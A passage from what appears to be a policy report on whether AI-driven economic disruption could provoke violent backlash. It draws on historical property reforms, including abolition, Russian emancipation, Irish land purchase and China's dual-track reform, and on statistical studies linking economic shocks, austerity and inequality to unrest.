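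The Reform Act changed institutions without a rupture. Property law survived, and Whigs and Tories agreed throughout on protecting private property and repressing unrest. But the Act gave the rioters nothing. It raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the population to 4–6 per cent, mainly by adding people with some property, and most farm labourers didn't get the vote until 1884. In 1832 the elite made concessions to the middle-class reformers who might have led the poor, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model it makes them to the poor themselves. Two years later, the new Parliament made poor relief harsher by requiring able-bodied applicants to enter a workhouse.

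Displaced workers in a modern democracy can already vote, which gives them a peaceful alternative that the Swing rioters lacked. A frightened government would therefore have to offer them something other than the vote, such as money, ownership or limits on the technology. Judging by 1832, it might offer these first to whichever discontented group was best organised.

### How long the machines were held back

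Attacks often delayed a machine's adoption by a few years, depending partly on how much its owners stood to gain. Griffin reports that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies from wide use until the late 1780s. In Lancashire, where the cotton industry was growing fast enough to absorb displaced workers, people soon accepted the first jennies. After strikes and arson in Wiltshire in 1802, most clothiers there waited several years before adopting shearing frames.

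Machine-breaking gained Yorkshire's croppers little time. According to figures E. P. Thompson quotes, the number of mechanical shears in the county rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, when more than three quarters of the 3,378 croppers lacked full-time work. Owners could also move, as John Heathcoat did when he took his lace business to Devon after attackers wrecked his machines at Loughborough, Leicestershire, in 1816.

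The farm labourers may have achieved more. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the labourers' movement the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* goes further, claiming that technology adoption and patenting both slowed for decades in areas that had riots. The published article's abstract and conclusions do not include this claim, so it deserves less confidence than the findings on what caused the riots.

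Farmers had less reason than mill owners to persist with machines. They paid for poor relief through local taxes, so a farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine could still have to help support them. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued after the riots that the machines were hardly profitable and that employing the men made more sense. When a machine saves its owner so little, the threat of a fire can be enough to make him give it up. AI that eliminated most of a firm's wage bill would be worth much more to its owner, who could afford guards, insurance or a move abroad.

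Threshing machines were also easy to reach, since they stood in barns near the homes of the men they replaced. A firm that uses AI over the internet may have nothing on its premises worth breaking. Its former employees could attack a data centre, but the firm might be able to switch to another within hours.

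## Gradual and abrupt changes of property in history

Threshing machines deprived English labourers of winter work but did not change who owned the land. Elsewhere, governments and rebels have changed the ownership of land, factories and enslaved people. Some of these changes took decades and others a few weeks, and the slower ones were not always more peaceful.

### Ending bondage

In 1833 the British Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the colonies and to pay the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of what the government spent in a year. Officials valued the roughly 800,000 enslaved people at about £45 million, so the cash covered about 44 per cent of their assessed value. The owners also received labour. From 1834, field workers had to serve them as "apprentices" for up to six years, unpaid for most of the week. The enslaved people got no money. After protests in the colonies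 and a campaign in Britain, apprenticeship ended two years early, in 1838.

Owners accepted this settlement and property law survived, but violence preceded the reform. At the end of 1831, as many as 60,000 enslaved Jamaicans joined a rising that had begun as a strike. The rebels killed about 14 white people, and soldiers and courts killed more than 500 enslaved people. The rising persuaded many people in Britain that slavery could not last, and the Reform Act of 1832 then removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament.

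In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, planters resisted equal rights even for free people of colour. The enslaved majority revolted in 1791 and won their freedom, then fought off an army that Napoleon sent in 1802 to restore French control. War and disease killed well over 100,000 people, and after independence in 1804 the new government had most of the remaining French residents killed. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs in compensation for the former owners. France later cut the sum to 90 million, but Haiti did not finish repaying the loans it took out to pay it until 1947.

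In March 1862, Abraham Lincoln tried to shorten the Civil War by proposing to pay slave owners to free the people they enslaved. He calculated that paying $400 for each enslaved person in Delaware would cost less than half a day of the war, and that 87 days' war spending would cover all the slave states that had stayed in the Union. Those states' representatives refused. At least 620,000 soldiers died before the war ended slavery for about four million people. Outside Washington, D.C., owners received almost no compensation. Some freed families received land in 1865, but President Andrew Johnson soon returned most of it to its former owners.

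Northern states had ended slavery very slowly and without a war. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 freed nobody on the day it passed. A girl born into slavery in 1779 could remain enslaved for life, and if she had a child in 1800, that child had to serve the mother's owner until 1828. The reform cost owners little, and slavery was a small part of the state's economy. In South Carolina, where more than half the population was enslaved in 1860, slavery was a large part of the economy, and ending it would have cost owners a lot.

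### Unrest after Russia's emancipation

In 1856 Alexander II of Russia warned Moscow's nobles that if the state did not abolish serfdom, the serfs would eventually do it themselves. He also had reason to fear the nobility. Nobles had murdered his grandfather, Paul I, in 1801, partly because Paul had decreed that landlords must leave their serfs a minimum amount of land.

The Emancipation Manifesto of 1861 was a compromise between the two dangers. Serfs became free at once but had to buy most of the land they farmed, typically by paying the state over 49 years. They could buy it only if the landlord agreed to sell, and until he did, they owed him money or labour for using it. Landlords also drew up the charters that fixed each village's land and dues. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863.

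Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, tested whether emancipation reduced unrest, as bargaining models predict. They coded 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle compiled by Soviet historians. They then compared serfs with peasants on land owned by the state or the royal family, whom the 1861 reform did not directly affect. A bad harvest or a change in record-keeping would not distort this comparison if it affected both groups equally.

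In 1861 and 1862, serfs' refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of their freedom rose by 720 per cent compared with the previous decade. Theft and violence, including land seizures, arson and murder, roughly quadrupled. There was no such rise among other peasants. The government used more than 80 regiments to restore order, and from 1863 disturbances fell to about their earlier level or slightly below. However, they were larger than before, and the government sent in the army more often.

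Most of the increase was in refusals, which are closer to a strike than to violent backlash. The Soviet historians also had a political motive for finding peasant revolts, but they wanted to show the whole peasantry in struggle, so they had no reason to look harder for revolts among serfs than among other peasants. Finkel and colleagues found the same pattern using a single archive, made up mainly of political police records.

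The terms of the reform explain much of the unrest. Of 387 disturbances about liberation, 350 arose from dissatisfaction with those terms. Nobles had reduced the size of peasant plots in most fertile regions while officials were still drafting the law. The state had few surveyors and knew little about individual estates, so it had to rely on landlords to carry out the law. Many peasants concluded that the manifesto was a forgery and waited for a second, more generous liberation from the tsar.

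Unrest over liberation was worst where fertile soil made the land worth fighting for and where village communes already organised work on the landlord's fields. This supports theories that both grievance and organisation matter. Rebellion had not become much easier, because the state kept its army and its restrictions on peasants' movement.

In Finkel and Gehlbach's *The Tocqueville Paradox*, people judge what they receive from a reform against what they were promised. Suppose one government promises a village 100 acres and the local nobles hand over 60, while another promises 50 and the nobles hand over 45. The first village gets more land, but it falls 40 acres short of the promise, while the second falls only 5 short. In the model, a more ambitious reform makes local elites deliver more but also raises the chance of rebellion.

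The pattern may not be limited to Russia. Finkel and Gehlbach's *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* also describes unrest after the abolition of feudal dues in revolutionary France and the end of private tax collection in the Ottoman Empire. A government that promised a generous AI dividend and let the AI companies calculate it would risk similar unrest.

### Soldiers, landlords and tenants

The government that took power in Japan in 1868 ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai, a class that carried swords. Samurai and their families made up about 6 per cent of the population, and their stipends took up around a third of public spending. The government taxed the stipends in 1873 and offered to buy them out. In 1876 it converted the remaining stipends into bonds, whether or not the holders agreed.

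The terms favoured small stipends. A samurai on 20 yen a year could get a bond worth 14 years' income that paid 7 per cent, or 19.6 yen a year. A lord on 100,000 yen got a bond worth five years' income that paid 5 per cent, or 25,000 yen a year. Inflation soon reduced the value of the small bonds, and the bonds did not compensate samurai for their lost rank. Commoners now served in the army, and earlier in 1876 the government had banned most samurai from wearing swords in public.

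Several small revolts failed before the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, in which some 30,000 samurai fought a conscript army for most of the year and more than 12,000 people died. Most of Japan's roughly 400,000 samurai households did not take up arms, even though they had lost the same privileges. Satsuma differed in its organisation, with a revered leader in Saigō Takamori, a network of private military schools and its own stores of weapons. The rebels were also the last who could hope to win, because the new army was growing stronger every year, like the rising side in Powell's model.

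In Ireland, violence came before the reform. Tenants organised against high rents and evictions from 1879, and police recorded about 300 rural offences in 1878 and more than 4,400 in 1881, many of them threatening letters. Parliament regulated rents first, then from 1885 increasingly lent tenants the money to buy their farms. The Wyndham Act of 1903 offered terms that could appeal to both landlords and tenants.

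Suppose a tenant paid £10 a year in rent. Under the 1903 Act he might pay the state £8 a year instead and own the farm after 68½ years. His yearly payment was 3.25 per cent of the loan, so £8 financed a price of £246. The Treasury added a bonus of 12 per cent, so the landlord received about £276. Invested at 3.25 per cent, this would earn him £9 a year without the trouble of collecting rent. The tenant saved £2, the landlord lost at most £1, and British taxpayers provided the bonus and took the risk on the loan.

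Land reform raised the share of Irish farmers who owned their land from about 3 per cent in 1870 to nearly two thirds by 1916. Ireland still broke with Britain by force in 1919–21, and landless labourers and small farmers seized estates in the west in 1920. But the new state kept the land registers and went on collecting the purchase payments, so most farmers' titles survived the change of regime.

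After the Second World War, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea each transferred much of their farmland to tenants within a few years. Japanese and Korean landlords received payments that inflation made nearly worthless. Taiwan compensated landlords better because it paid them partly in bonds whose value followed crop prices and partly in shares of state companies. None of the three reforms provoked a landlords' revolt.

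Landlords in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea were in no position to resist land reform. The American army occupied Japan. Taiwan's government had come from the Chinese mainland and owed local landlords nothing, and its troops had killed thousands of Taiwanese after protests in 1947. South Korea's leaders feared that tenants would support the communist North, which had already redistributed its land. These reforms show that fast expropriation can leave a secure property system, but only after war and repression had removed the people who would have blocked it.

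Zimbabwe tried gradual reform first. The agreement that led to independence in 1980 largely limited the government, for ten years, to buying land from willing sellers. By the late 1990s the government had resettled about 70,000 families, fewer than half its target, and around 4,500 mostly white farmers still held much of the best land. In February 2000 voters rejected a constitution that would have let the government take farms without paying for the land itself. Veterans of the independence war and supporters of the ruling party then began to occupy farms, and the government later seized most of them.

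Attackers in Zimbabwe killed about a dozen white farmers and a larger number of black farm workers and opposition supporters. Hundreds of thousands of workers lost jobs or homes. When the Supreme Court ruled against the farm occupations, a crowd invaded its building, and the chief justice left office early under government pressure. A 2005 constitutional amendment barred owners from challenging the seizures in court. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but five years later it had paid only a tiny part. The party in power led the attack in Zimbabwe, which of all these cases most closely matches the fear that an attack on owners will spread to the courts.

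### Land reform and later wars

Peru's military government, which had seized power in 1968, expropriated large estates between 1969 and 1980. A war with the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path followed, and a truth commission estimated that it killed about 69,000 people. Albertus (2020), in *Land Reform and Civil Conflict*, found that places with more land reform later had less killing. The study compared districts just inside and just outside the cores of the zones through which the government had organised its reform. The zone boundaries did not entirely follow older administrative borders, so these districts should have been similar in other ways.

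Albertus gives several reasons for the lower violence. Peasants with land had more to lose by supporting an armed group, and the reform undercut the appeal of the Marxist left. Communities had also built organisations that they later used to deter violence. Closer links with the state helped the army gather intelligence, so some of the calm came from better policing rather than greater contentment. The result is still the best evidence among these cases that redistribution can reduce violence, and it came from a rapid reform under a dictatorship.

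Colombia's experience was nearly the reverse. Powerful landowners blocked most large-scale reform, and the rest was slow and thinly spread, according to Albertus and Kaplan in *Land Reform as a Counterinsurgency Policy*. Finkel and colleagues cite Albertus and Kaplan's estimates as consistent with the Russian pattern, in which rebellion increased after reform. Such limited reform can encourage people to fight for land while giving land to few of them. In *Land Reform and Rural Conflict*, Albertus advises governments to make reforms large enough to reduce grievances and to support them with farm supplies, infrastructure and credit.

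Land reform can provoke violence from the landowners it threatens as well as from the peasants it disappoints, because landowners can organise too. In *Land Inequality and Rural Unrest*, a study of Brazil's land reform from 1988 to 2013, Albertus, Brambor and Ceneviva argue that unequal landholding matters partly because it affects how well landowners can act together.

### China's two tracks

When China began to dismantle central planning in the late 1970s, it kept the old plan running and let a market grow beside it. Under this dual-track system, producers delivered a fixed quantity at the planned price and could sell the rest at market prices. Lau, Qian and Roland, in *Reform without Losers*, show how this could improve efficiency without making anyone worse off.

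Suppose a mine has to deliver 100 tonnes of coal a year to a power station at 40 yuan a tonne, and the market price would be 70. If the government freed all prices at once, the power station would pay 3,000 yuan more for the same coal. Under the dual track it still pays 40, so it loses nothing. The mine can dig another 20 tonnes at a cost of 50 each and sell them at 70, for a profit of 400 yuan. If the buyers of this extra coal were willing to pay 80 a tonne, they gain 200 yuan.

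Some of the coal might be worth only 60 yuan a tonne to the power station. If the rules allow resale, it can sell that coal at 70 and keep the difference. The coal then goes to the same users as in a free market, while the old plan amounts to a fixed payment of 3,000 yuan from the mine to the power station. Neither side can change that payment by producing or using less, so it does not discourage work or thrift.

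The state has to enforce the old deliveries, or the mine will sell all its coal at 70 and the power station will lose. China's government was strong enough to do this. Between 1978 and 1988 the state bought a nearly constant amount of domestic grain, 47.8 million tonnes at the start and 50.5 million at the end, while the harvest grew from about 305 million to 394 million. Similarly, existing state employees kept their permanent jobs, but most new ones worked under contracts that were easier to end.

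*Dual Track Liberalization* shows that people who expect a reform to change prices may shift when they buy or sell, and so undo the reform's gains. For example, if a shop sells cheap cloth without rationing it, customers who expect the price to rise will buy up the stock, and latecomers will get none. Dual-track liberalization avoids this problem if the old system fixed quantities as well as prices, as central planning generally did. Labour markets rarely fix quantities this way, so a similar plan for AI would need another way to record what each worker was owed.

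China's market reforms were gradual, but they still contributed to unrest. Officials bought goods at low plan prices and resold them at higher market prices. In August 1988, news that the government would lift more price controls led to panic buying and runs on banks. Anger over inflation and profiteering, along with demands for political freedom, led to the protests of 1989. The army then killed hundreds of people in Beijing, possibly thousands.

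Existing workers also lost their protection. *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System* finds that winding down the plan can leave some state employees, who had enjoyed its low prices, worse off while others gain. State firms laid off roughly 30 million people between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. Tens of thousands protested in the industrial cities of Daqing and Liaoyang in 2002, and police jailed some of the organisers, but no national revolt followed. Fast growth created other jobs, and many dismissed workers received modest benefits.

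"Reform without losers" therefore describes the first fifteen years or so better than the years that followed. By the time the government broke its promise, state workers were a smaller part of the economy and had less power to resist. This is another example of the commitment problem, although in this case nobody revolted early to prevent the broken promise. A guarantee that protects people only while AI remains a small part of the economy could end the same way.

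### Sudden losses in Russia and Albania

Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and privatised more than 15,000 medium and large firms by the middle of 1994. Prices rose about 26-fold in the first year, which wiped out people's savings. Output fell by around 40 per cent during the decade, and men's life expectancy dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Russia did not have an uprising, which suggests that fast, badly compensated losses do not reliably cause them.

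Millions of Russians lost wages and savings without a general revolt, though there were strikes, and unpaid miners blocked railways in 1998. The worst political violence in Moscow came in October 1993, when President Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to shell the parliament, which opposed him partly over economic policy. The official death toll for the crisis was 147. A far deadlier war began in Chechnya the next year, but it was fought over independence.

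One reason may be that the people best placed to resist received a share. Every citizen got a privatisation voucher, but Finkel and Gehlbach note that managers and employees organised the conversion of their own firms and the first allocation of shares. Firms also tended to delay or cut wages instead of dismissing everybody, so workers stayed connected to their employer and sometimes kept access to its housing and clinics. Many families also grew food. This did not make the reform fair, and a few businessmen later acquired some of the most valuable companies very cheaply.

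Albania's losses came after its economy had grown by about 9 per cent a year from 1993 to 1996. The banks worked badly, and people put their savings into companies that offered very high interest. Many of these were pyramid schemes, which paid earlier investors with money from later ones. According to Jarvis (2000), in *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania*, the schemes' debts to investors reached almost half of annual national income. By late 1996 one scheme was offering to triple people's money in three months, and families had sold houses and livestock to join.

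Several of the schemes had paid for election advertising for the ruling party, which won a May 1996 election that many people thought was rigged. The first scheme defaulted in November. In January 1997 a larger one, Gjallica, declared bankruptcy, which set off riots, especially in its home city of Vlorë. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997) puts the lost savings at about $1.5 billion and says the crisis escalated rapidly in February. Soldiers deserted, and crowds took hundreds of thousands of weapons from army depots.

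About 2,000 people died and the government fell. Throughout the violence, the government refused, with the opposition's support, to compensate investors from the budget. Jarvis praises the decision because it made the economy easier to stabilise afterwards. Investors in two schemes that had kept money in banks recovered about half of it or slightly more. National income fell by 7 per cent in 1997 and grew by 8 per cent in 1998, a faster recovery than one might expect after such a collapse of order.

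Albania fits Davies's theory that a sharp reversal after a period of improvement is especially dangerous. Albanian investors also lost their money at nearly the same time, could connect their losses with the government, and lived near poorly guarded weapons. The losses in Russia were a larger part of most people's lives, but they came in many forms over several years. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. Still, Albania's experience does show that a financial crash could lead to violence faster than unemployment, for instance if people put their savings into AI shares that politicians had promoted and the shares then collapsed.

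### Does going slowly keep the peace?

Governments often choose to change property rights slowly where they expect little trouble. Finkel and colleagues point out that Prussia and Austria-Hungary freed their peasants over decades, and that their rulers feared revolt less than the tsar did and acted largely to improve state finances. A peaceful outcome in these countries might owe more to calmer peasants than to slower reform. Even so, Austria abolished the last labour dues during the revolution of 1848.

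Comparing how often gradual and abrupt property reforms lead to violence can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a reform has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious violence in each of 50 calm countries and a 50 per cent chance in each of 50 tense ones, whatever its speed. If 40 of the calm countries and 10 of the tense ones choose gradual reform, and the rest choose abrupt reform, we would expect serious violence after 14 per cent of the gradual reforms and 41 per cent of the abrupt ones, even though speed has no effect.

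Of the 50 gradual reforms, 40 would then take place in calm countries and 10 in tense ones. About 7 of the 50 gradual reforms would turn violent, compared with about 20 of the 50 abrupt ones. Abrupt reforms would turn violent nearly three times as often, even though the pace of reform had no effect on violence. This selection problem affects any list of historical cases, including the one here.

The studies of Russia and Peru partly avoid this problem by comparing groups or places within one country. But they compare more reform with less or none, rather than fast reform with slow reform. They offer better evidence on whether people receive what they were promised than on how long that takes. Powell's model still gives a reason to expect large, sudden shifts of power to be dangerous. The historical evidence is consistent with that view but barely tests it.

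Gradual reform also harms the people who have to wait for it. Apprenticeship made enslaved people keep working for their former owners as part of the payment for their own freedom, and Pennsylvania left some people in slavery for life. These reforms would look peaceful in a count of riots, because the violence that kept people in bondage was legal. In Zimbabwe, two decades of slow land purchases left a real injustice in place, which a government in political trouble could then exploit. Gradual reform probably has to move fast enough that the people waiting for it can see it reaching them.

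Without violence, some of the reforms would probably have come later or not at all. The Jamaican rising helped end slavery, and Irish land agitation pushed Parliament to act. But violence strengthened opposition to the Luddites' bill, and it helped Zimbabwe's government escape the control of its own courts. Rebels cannot easily predict which effect their violence will have.

The historian Walter Scheidel makes a much stronger claim for violence in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that large reductions in inequality have come from four kinds of catastrophe: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state collapse and deadly plague. The *Review of Walter Scheidel’s The Great Leveler* (2019) summarises his thesis as the claim that only violence reduces inequality significantly, and praises the amount of evidence in the book. Payne's review, also titled *The Great Leveler*, quotes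 Thomas Piketty, who also stresses war, as holding that its chaos reduced inequality in the twentieth century.

If Scheidel is right, governments may never peacefully make transfers large enough to offset a great concentration of AI wealth. But his claim is about what reduces inequality, so it does not imply that high inequality leads to violence. Very unequal societies have often lasted for centuries.

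Critics also question whether reducing inequality requires a catastrophe. A P2P Foundation wiki page, *Violence and the History of Inequality from the Stone Age*, objects that inequality fell in several countries in the 1950s and 1960s without a recent catastrophe, which Scheidel acknowledges but quickly sets aside. In *The Great Leveler*, a review for the London School of Economics, Iacono (2018) hopes that Scheidel's book will prompt scholars to look for peaceful ways to reduce inequality. Irish land purchase is one candidate. It ended the landlords' hold on the countryside mostly by paying them, which made land ownership much more equal but left the landlords rich.

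Plague and war, two of the catastrophes Scheidel credits with reducing inequality, might not do so in an economy run by AI. Plague raised wages in medieval Europe because workers became scarce, and twentieth-century governments imposed heavy taxes on the rich partly because they needed millions of soldiers. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, neither a plague nor a war would give ordinary people the same bargaining power, though revolution and state collapse could still destroy fortunes.

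Compensation in these cases went mostly to people who could block the change or fight it. Slave owners, samurai and Irish landlords got bonds or cash, while the enslaved, Irish labourers and Zimbabwean farm workers got little or nothing. Workers displaced by AI could end up in either group, depending on whether they still have votes that count, or labour that employers need, when the terms are settled. Paying the losers is easier when the money comes from a growing economy, as in China, or an outside treasury, as in Ireland, and AI might well produce such growth.

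| Case | Speed | Who lost | Compensation | Who could block it | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1833–38 | Five years | Owners, in part | £20 million to owners; none to the enslaved | Planters, less after 1832 | Revolt before; little after |
| Haiti, 1791–1804 | Rupture | Owners | Haiti paid owners from 1825 | Planters and France | Extreme |
| United States, 1861–65 | Four years | Owners | Almost none | Slave states | At least 620,000 soldiers died |
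| Russia, 1861 | Freedom at once; land over decades | Nobles and many serfs | To nobles, from peasants | Nobles | Rose for two years |
| Japan's samurai, 1873–77 | About three years | Samurai | Bonds | Armed samurai | Over 12,000 deaths |
| Ireland, 1885–1920s | About 40 years | Landlords, slightly | Market price and bonus | Landlords | Mostly before; some land seizures later |
| East Asian land reform, after 1945 | A few years | Landlords | Partial; best in Taiwan | Almost nobody | War and repression before; little after |
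| Peru, 1969–80 | Eleven years | Estate owners | Bonds that lost their value | Few, under military rule | Less later where reform went further |
| Zimbabwe, from 2000 | A few years, after two slow decades | Farmers and farm workers | Very little | Courts, until the government overrode them | Dozens killed; courts damaged |
| China, 1978–early 2000s | Over 20 years | State workers, late on | Plan prices and jobs, then modest benefits | Officials | Killings in 1989; scattered protests later |
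| Russia, 1992–94 | Under three years | Savers and workers | Vouchers; shares for insiders | Managers and parliament | No mass revolt; 147 deaths in 1993 |
| Albania, 1997 | Weeks | Savers | Part of deposits in two schemes | Nobody, once the schemes failed | About 2,000 deaths |

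## Statistical studies of economic shocks, transfers and violence

The best evidence on whether economic losses lead to violence comes from natural experiments, which study changes that the people affected didn't control. Colombian farmers, for example, have no say in the world price of coffee. If the price falls, and violence then rises more in coffee districts than elsewhere, the fall is probably the cause. Comparing governments that reform at different speeds is a poor way to learn what causes violence, because governments that expect trouble may choose a different pace from those that don't.

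### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tracked attacks and casualties in about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during a civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. When the coffee price fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003, guerrilla attacks rose by 4 per cent, paramilitary attacks by 7 per cent and casualties by 6 per cent in the average coffee municipality, relative to places that grew none. When the oil price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and by 27 per cent in the average one that transported oil. These figures come from a draft of the article that Dube and Vargas published in 2013.

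The fall in coffee prices and the rise in oil prices both increased violence, as Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model predicts. Coffee production needs a lot of labour, so the lower price reduced rural wages at a time when armed groups were recruiting, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage. Higher oil prices had little effect on wages because oil production relies mostly on capital, but they increased local government revenue, which armed groups stole. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their municipal budgets.

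Dube and Vargas found the same contrast between other farm exports, such as sugar and bananas, and other natural resources, such as coal and gold. They also used satellite images to check whether a switch by coffee farmers to coca, the raw material of cocaine, might explain the violence. They found that the coffee slump had not led to more coca planting in coffee areas.

The pattern seems to hold outside Colombia. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) pooled 46 natural experiments and found that commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average, but that higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. Researchers disagree more about whether price shocks start wars or only worsen existing ones. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014) found no clear effect on new wars across developing countries, but the result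 depends on how one weights each country's exports.

AI that replaces workers could lower wages, as falling coffee prices did in Colombia, while creating wealth that somebody might seize, as rising oil prices did. Most of that wealth would be harder to steal than a town's budget, although a town that lived on taxes from a data centre would have a budget that could be stolen in the same way. A larger difference is that Colombia already had armed groups that paid their fighters. Even there, a two-thirds fall in the price of coffee, the main crop, raised casualties by only 6 per cent.

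### Lost factory jobs in Mexico and Brazil

In *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2018) studied manufacturing workers who lost their jobs because Chinese firms competed with Mexican ones for American customers. This is closer to the AI case than a coffee slump. They predicted how much Chinese competition each of about 520 urban municipalities would face, based on the industries it already had, and used that prediction to isolate job losses that local crime had not caused.

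Between 2007 and 2010, a one-standard-deviation loss of factory jobs, equal to about 5 per cent of the non-farm workforce, added 5.4 drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 people, compared with an average rise of 15. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are just about compatible with no effect. Job losses among young men with little schooling seemed to increase homicides more than twice as much. The same job losses did not predict changes in violence during the previous fifteen years, so violence was probably not already rising faster in the cities that lost more jobs.

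The effect depended heavily on whether drug traffickers were already there.

| Drug trade in the municipality | Municipalities | Extra drug-related homicides per 100,000 | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | −0.4 | −2.5 to 1.7 |
| Any gang or major organisation | 376 | 7.2 | −0.4 to 14.8 |
| Major trafficking organisation | 293 | 30.1 | 2.7 to 57.5 |

Dell and colleagues think that unemployment made lookouts cheaper to hire. Lookouts need local knowledge, so a gang cannot easily bring them in from elsewhere, and cheap ones make a route more profitable and more worth fighting over. Cocaine seizures rose in the same places, which fits this account. Most of the killings were of traffickers by other traffickers. The unemployed did not attack factory owners or the officials who had opened the country to trade, so very little of this violence was the kind of backlash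 this report examines. People thought less of politicians where jobs had been lost, but the mayor's party was no more likely to lose office.

Violence can also rise because there is more money to fight over, even when nobody loses a job. Marginal Revolution's *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of the free-trade agreement that Mexico, the United States and Canada began in 1994. Drug-related homicides rose by 2.1 per 100,000 people, or 26 per cent of the earlier average, in municipalities on the likely smuggling routes. The researchers attribute the rise to higher trafficking profits and find that changes in workers' prospects cannot explain it.

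Unlike the studies above, which follow places, Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio (2022) followed individuals by linking Brazil's employment records to its criminal cases from 2009 to 2017. Workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became 23 per cent more likely to commit a crime, and the increase came entirely from those who were young or had not been in the job for long. If 10 in every 1,000 workers would have committed a crime without a layoff, about 12 would after one. Job loss pushes some people into crime, but nearly everyone who loses a job stays within the law.

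### Budget cuts in Europe

People may react more strongly when a government takes something away than when an employer does. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these incidents a year when public spending rose, and about four when it fell by 5 per cent of national income or more. Tax rises made little difference.

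Recessions could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked at cuts that governments seemed to have copied from their neighbours. They left out neighbours that had unrest of their own, because it might have spread across the border. With this method, they estimate that a cut of 2.5 per cent of national income leads to 1.7 more incidents a year for every 10 million people, about ten times the figure from a simple comparison. They suggest that the simple comparison gives too low a figure because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. That is plausible, but neighbours' policies predict a country's own cuts only moderately well, which can make such estimates unstable. The conclusion that cuts cause unrest is safer than either estimate of the size of the effect.

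Much of this unrest was peaceful, since the counts include demonstrations and strikes as well as riots. The link between cuts and assassinations or attempted coups was weak. The effect appeared only in full democracies. Citizens of autocracies may have been too frightened to protest, or the New York Times, whose articles supplied the counts, may not have reported their protests. Cuts could therefore look harmless in countries that repress protest.

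Two findings are relevant to how people might react to AI. In the years after 1970, for which better data exist, changes in unemployment did not predict unrest once Ponticelli and Voth controlled for growth and public spending. This fits the view that people mobilise more easily when they can name whoever harmed them, since they can blame the government for its budget but often have nobody specific to blame for a rise in unemployment. People also reacted to announcements. French protests in 1995 peaked in the weeks after Prime Minister Alain Juppé presented his austerity plan to parliament, before most of the cuts could have affected anyone.

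AI might lead to cuts in government spending as well as job losses. Suppose a government raises 20 per cent of national income by taxing wages, and AI reduces labour's share of income by a quarter while total income stays the same. Revenue would fall by 5 per cent of national income. If the government cut spending by the same amount, the cut would be as large as those after which European countries averaged four incidents a year. The government could avoid the cut by taxing capital instead, and faster growth would make up some of the lost revenue.

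### Inequality between people and between groups

Early statistical work suggested little connection between inequality and civil war. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) examined wars between 1960 and 1999 and found that neither income inequality nor unequal landholding predicted them well. They concluded that the opportunity to finance and staff a rebellion matters more than grievance. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003), who covered 1945 to 1999, also found no clear effect of income inequality.

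One problem was that many of the countries with wars had few reliable income surveys. Another was that both studies used the Gini coefficient, which compares individuals and ignores which group they belong to. For example, two countries might each have two ethnic groups of 50 people, with half the population earning 1 and the other half earning 3. In the first country, each group is half rich and half poor. In the second, one group is all rich and the other is all poor. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 in both countries, but only in the second could a leader easily persuade one group that the other was robbing it.

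Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch (2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with local estimates of economic output to test whether inequality between groups was linked to civil war. Between 1991 and 2005, groups much poorer than their country's average were more likely to fight the government, possibly to gain a share of the wealth. Groups much richer than average were also more likely to fight, possibly to stop sharing theirs.

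AI would therefore be more likely to provoke violence if its gains and losses followed existing divisions between regions, religions or ethnic groups. Losses across a whole occupation, such as accountancy, would anger people, but they would be spread among all of these groups. Ownership of AI firms might divide a country more sharply, because a region that hosted the most profitable ones could resist subsidizing the rest of the country.

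Inequality between individuals can still matter for attacks on property, which seldom grow into civil war. Daniel Hidalgo and colleagues (2010) studied land occupations in Brazil, using rainfall to isolate changes in farm income. Falls in income caused the rural poor to invade more large estates. The effect was twice as large where land was very unequally divided as where inequality was average. Brazil's constitution lets the government expropriate unproductive estates for land reform, so occupiers could hope to gain legal title to the land, which people occupying a data center could not expect.

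### Robots and elections

Industrial robots are probably the best precedent for AI in rich democracies. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job would be a misleading measure of his exposure to robots, because robots might be the reason he had it. A welder who became a taxi driver when his factory automated would seem unaffected.

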